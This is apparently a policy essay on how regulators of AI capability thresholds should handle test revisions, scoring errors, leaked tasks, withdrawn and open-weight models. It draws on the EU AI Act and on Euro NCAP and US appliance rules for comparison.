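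Regulation 2026/1744 shows how this kind of exemption can grow. It postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and moved the cutoff for the exemption to match. Under the original text, a system released in mid-2027 would have had to comply. Now it stays exempt if its provider leaves the design unchanged.

Another weakness of this policy for a capability law is that people can get more out of a model without changing it, by giving it better tools or more computing time. Developers may also disagree with the regulator about which changes are material. Euro NCAP deals with this by asking carmakers to confirm every 12 months that a rated car's hardware and software are unchanged, or that any changes keep its test scores within 10% of the original and don't lower its star rating. If a carmaker doesn't report a facelift, the programme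 may assume that the new version falls short of the old rating. Requiring developers to report changes would suit AI as well, but the 10% margin would be too loose near a threshold. A model that scored 47 on version 1 could rise to 51 and cross the threshold of 50 while staying within the margin.

Stating the test version is the most accurate policy, because the regulator found only that a model was below the threshold on version 1. It also helps anyone who relies on the result. Fleet Auto News advises companies that buy only five-star cars to specify the date of the rating. It gives the example of the Toyota Prado, which lost its ANCAP rating in January 2023 because no newer model had been tested within six years. Similarly, under US appliance guidance reproduced by Power Systems Design, a manufacturer can't use a new test to show that it meets the old standard if results from the old and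 new procedures aren't comparable.

On its own, though, this policy would leave developers with little to rely on. If the regulator refreshed its test every six months, every determination would lapse with each refresh, and the regulator would have to re-test all models on sale at once. It seems better to state the test version on every determination but let the determination stand for a year or two, or until a material change if that comes first.

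### The AI Act's rules for existing models

General-purpose models get a deadline instead of an exemption. Under Article 111(3), a developer that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, whether or not the model changes. Similar models are therefore treated very differently. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so it gets the extra time, but OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and missed the cutoff by less than a week. Any cutoff has this effect, but a deadline still seems better than a permanent exemption for a law about dangerous abilities, because an unchanged model is as dangerous as when it was released.

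Under Article 52(5), in the European Commission's online edition, a developer whose model the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk can also request a reassessment six months after the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer can ask again after another six months.

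Article 52(5) lets a developer request a reassessment, but the Commission only has to take the request into account and need not reassess the model. This right covers only models that the Commission designated itself, so it excludes those that entered the class by passing the compute threshold. Regulation 2026/1744 left both Article 52 and the 2027 deadline unchanged.

Article 111 covers models on the market before the rules applied, and Article 52 handles designations one at a time. Neither deals with a change of test. If the Commission added a benchmark or raised the compute threshold, the Act would have no express rule for models already classified. The Commission would have to address them in the delegated act that made the change.

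### Below the threshold on version 1, above it on version 2

Suppose a developer has sold a model for a year, relying on its score of 47 on version 1 of the three-hour test, where the cut score is 50. The regulator then runs the model on version 2, and it gives the same results as before on the 80 tasks that both versions share.

| Tasks | Solved by this model | Expected from a three-hour model |
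|---|---|---|
| Twenty 45-minute tasks (version 1 only) | 14 | 16 |
| Eighty shared tasks | 33 | 34 |
| Twenty 24-hour tasks (version 2 only) | 4 | 2 |
| **Total on version 1** | 47 | 50 |
| **Total on version 2** | 37 | 36 |
| **All 120 tasks** | 51 | 52 |

The model is below the threshold on version 1 and above it on version 2, but the two results hardly conflict. Across all 120 tasks, it solved one fewer than a three-hour model would be expected to, a difference well within chance. A regulator that replaced the old result with the new one would impose a duty because of two lucky successes on very long tasks. Combining the results and calling them inconclusive would be more accurate. The developer might then have to notify the regulator but not withdraw the model.

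Appliance makers have run into a similar problem. In comments on a proposed conversion for water heaters, the trade body AHRI (2016) objected that the new minimum for one class of oil-fired heater would be 0.649, although tests of an existing model had averaged 0.642. It asked the Department of Energy to lower the minimum by 0.02. Grandfathering is a narrower remedy, because it protects the products that the conversion treated unfairly without relaxing the standard for future ones.

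Sometimes a result changes because the new test measures different things. When Euro NCAP first tested the Fiat Punto in 2005, it gave the car five stars for protecting adults and three for protecting children, according to Auto Express' *Fiat Punto scores first ever zero star Euro NCAP safety rating*. In 2017 it tested the car again and gave it no stars. Euro NCAP's *Fading Stars* (2017) explains that the car still protected people in a crash well enough for at least two stars, but it scored no points for driver assistance, and the rules required a minimum in every area.

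The Punto's 2005 rating wasn't a mistake. The programme later raised its standard on purpose, which is reasonable for advice to car buyers. If version 2 of a capability test also deliberately added a new kind of work, a higher score wouldn't show that the old determination was wrong. The regulator would have changed the threshold, and only the legislature should decide whether older models have to meet the new one.

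If the regulator is confident that the model really is above the threshold, the duty should apply from the date of the new determination, with some time to comply. Part of the duty may no longer be possible to meet, because the three-hour law requires an outside examination before release and this model has been on sale for a year. The legislature would have to write an equivalent requirement for such models, such as an examination within 60 days while the model stays on the market.

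### Above the threshold on version 1, below it on version 2

A duty should normally lapse if better evidence shows that the model never had the ability. Keeping it would cost the developer money without making anyone safer, and would put the model at a disadvantage to equally capable newer models.

A developer can keep trying to escape the duty. If the regulator introduced a new version every six months and ended the duty after any score below the cut, the developer of a model with a four-hour horizon would have six chances in three years and, if the results were independent, a 39% probability of escaping. The regulator could prevent most such escapes by basing its decision on the combined results from all valid versions. The AI Act's six-month wait and its requirement for new reasons would also discourage repeated attempts.

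Under a frontier-relative threshold, the duty should lapse even if the first determination was right, because other models have overtaken the designated one, though it hasn't lost any ability. This looks like a good reason to ask for reassessment under Article 52, since the stronger models would have appeared after the designation. A six-month wait is fairly short for this purpose. In the earlier example of a law that covers models up to a year behind the frontier, the four-hour model stopped being covered after about eight and a half months.

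### Leaked and wrongly scored tasks

A regulator can sometimes correct an old determination without running the model again. Suppose an audit of version 1 finds ten bad tasks, two at each length. Dropping them lowers the cut score from 50 to 45.

If the scoring program had rejected working solutions to those ten tasks, a model that scored 47 may have received credit for only one of them. With the tasks removed, it has 46 out of 90, which is above the threshold. If the answers had leaked instead, a model that scored 53 may have solved all ten. It now has 43 out of 90, which is below the threshold.

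The regulator can do this only if it kept the result of every task, not just the total. If it also kept the transcripts, it can re-mark the rejected solutions instead of dropping the tasks. Both models are still close enough to the cut score that chance could affect whether they pass, so a re-test would be better if the regulator has clean tasks to spare.

Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) distinguishes a "retest", which replaces an invalid result, from a "reassessment", which covers a car that the maker has improved and whose result appears beside the original rating. If a test broke the protocol, Euro NCAP repeats it unless the fault makes no material difference to the rating. A laboratory that caused the fault repeats the test without charge. If inspectors find prototype parts in the car, the carmaker pays and cannot use one of the methods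 of selecting test cars for its next two models.

An AI regulator could adopt the same rules on materiality and cost. It shouldn't copy the practice of leaving invalid results unpublished, because an old determination may have affected other companies. If the corrected model was one of the anchors for version 2, the regulator may also have to recalculate that version's cut score, which could change the result for any model near the threshold.

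EU law doesn't clearly provide for this kind of correction. If an error in the answer key is discovered after the designation, the Commission could argue that the reason had not "arisen since", because the key was already wrong on the day of the designation. The developer could ask the EU's courts to annul the decision, but it normally has only about two months to do so, and an audit may take much longer to find the error.

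A new provision in Regulation 2026/1744 lets the AI Office reopen an investigation into an AI system that it ended by accepting binding commitments from a company. The office can do this if the facts have changed materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if the company gave incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A capability law could use the same grounds, but it would need to add faults in the regulator's own test.

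### Withdrawn models

METR could not re-measure some older models because companies had withdrawn them. A regulator could often re-measure a withdrawn model, because the developer usually still has the weights and the law could require it to keep them for a few years.

Once a model is off the market, most of the duties attached to it have no purpose, and a re-test is worth doing only if the old result still affects something else, such as a dispute about a past fine, a newer model built from the old one, or a cut score that the regulator set with the old model as an anchor. If the weights no longer exist, the regulator has to work from its records. If the records leave the result uncertain, the regulator should let the determination stand but not use it against the developer or for any new decision.

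A developer could also bring back a withdrawn model and claim its old determination. Euro NCAP suspends a car's rating if nobody has registered the car by the end of March in the year after it was rated. Once registrations reach 100, Euro NCAP restores the rating only if the test protocols have not changed. Otherwise the rating is invalid and the car becomes eligible for the latest test. The same rule would work for AI models, since a developer that relaunches a product can reasonably wait for a new test.

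### Open weights that people have already copied

If version 1 of the test put an open model below the threshold and version 2 puts it above, the regulator can't undo the release. Thousands of people may have original or modified copies, and most won't know that the model's legal status has changed.

Some duties are still practical. The developer can notify the regulator, and outside evaluators can download the model, which makes it easier to examine than a closed one. But a duty to restrict access would achieve little, and a fine for a release that the old determination allowed would be a retroactive penalty.

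Product rules often treat existing units differently from newly made ones. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program for Consumer Products and Certain Commercial and Industrial Equipment* (2016) notes that any water heater made before a new test took effect in July 2015 counts as compliant if it met the standards that applied when it was made. Euro NCAP similarly lets existing cars keep a rating that newly built ones have lost. An AI regulator could leave existing users alone and apply new duties to the developer and to companies that run the model as a commercial service. This would protect people less than the water heater rule does, because anyone with a copy of the model's weights can make another copy at almost no cost.

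### Errors that freed a model and errors that burdened it

Correcting a mistaken determination should require the same standard of evidence whether the mistake imposed a duty or exempted a model, but the timing should differ. The regulator can lift a mistaken duty the day it finds the error and refund any fees, because nobody will have made plans that depended on being regulated. A developer whose model was wrongly exempted has probably signed contracts and built products around the model, so it needs some notice. That notice should be short if the model is dangerous, since the public carries the risk while the developer adjusts.

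Developers will also report only the errors that burden them. If the regulator corrected only those errors, almost all of its corrections would weaken the law. When it finds an error, it should therefore re-score every model close enough to the cut score for the error to change the result, including models whose developers are happy with the result.

A legislature could go too far in the other direction by giving an AI law a strict version of the "anti-backsliding" rule in US appliance law, which stops the Department of Energy from weakening an efficiency standard. The regulator could then never correct a cut score that it had set too low. For example, if it mistakenly set the cut score on version 2 at 32 instead of 36, the duty would begin at a horizon of about two hours and 25 minutes instead of three hours.

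When an error can't be reversed, it makes more sense to prevent it than to plan to correct it. The three-hour law could use a stricter cut score for models whose developers intend to publish the weights. If that score were 45 on version 1 instead of 50, the chance of wrongly exempting a model with a four-hour horizon would fall from 8% to under 1%, but the chance of wrongly covering a model with a two-hour horizon would rise from 4% to about 27%. That increase seems acceptable if the law requires an outside examination before release, but too large if it bans publishing the weights.
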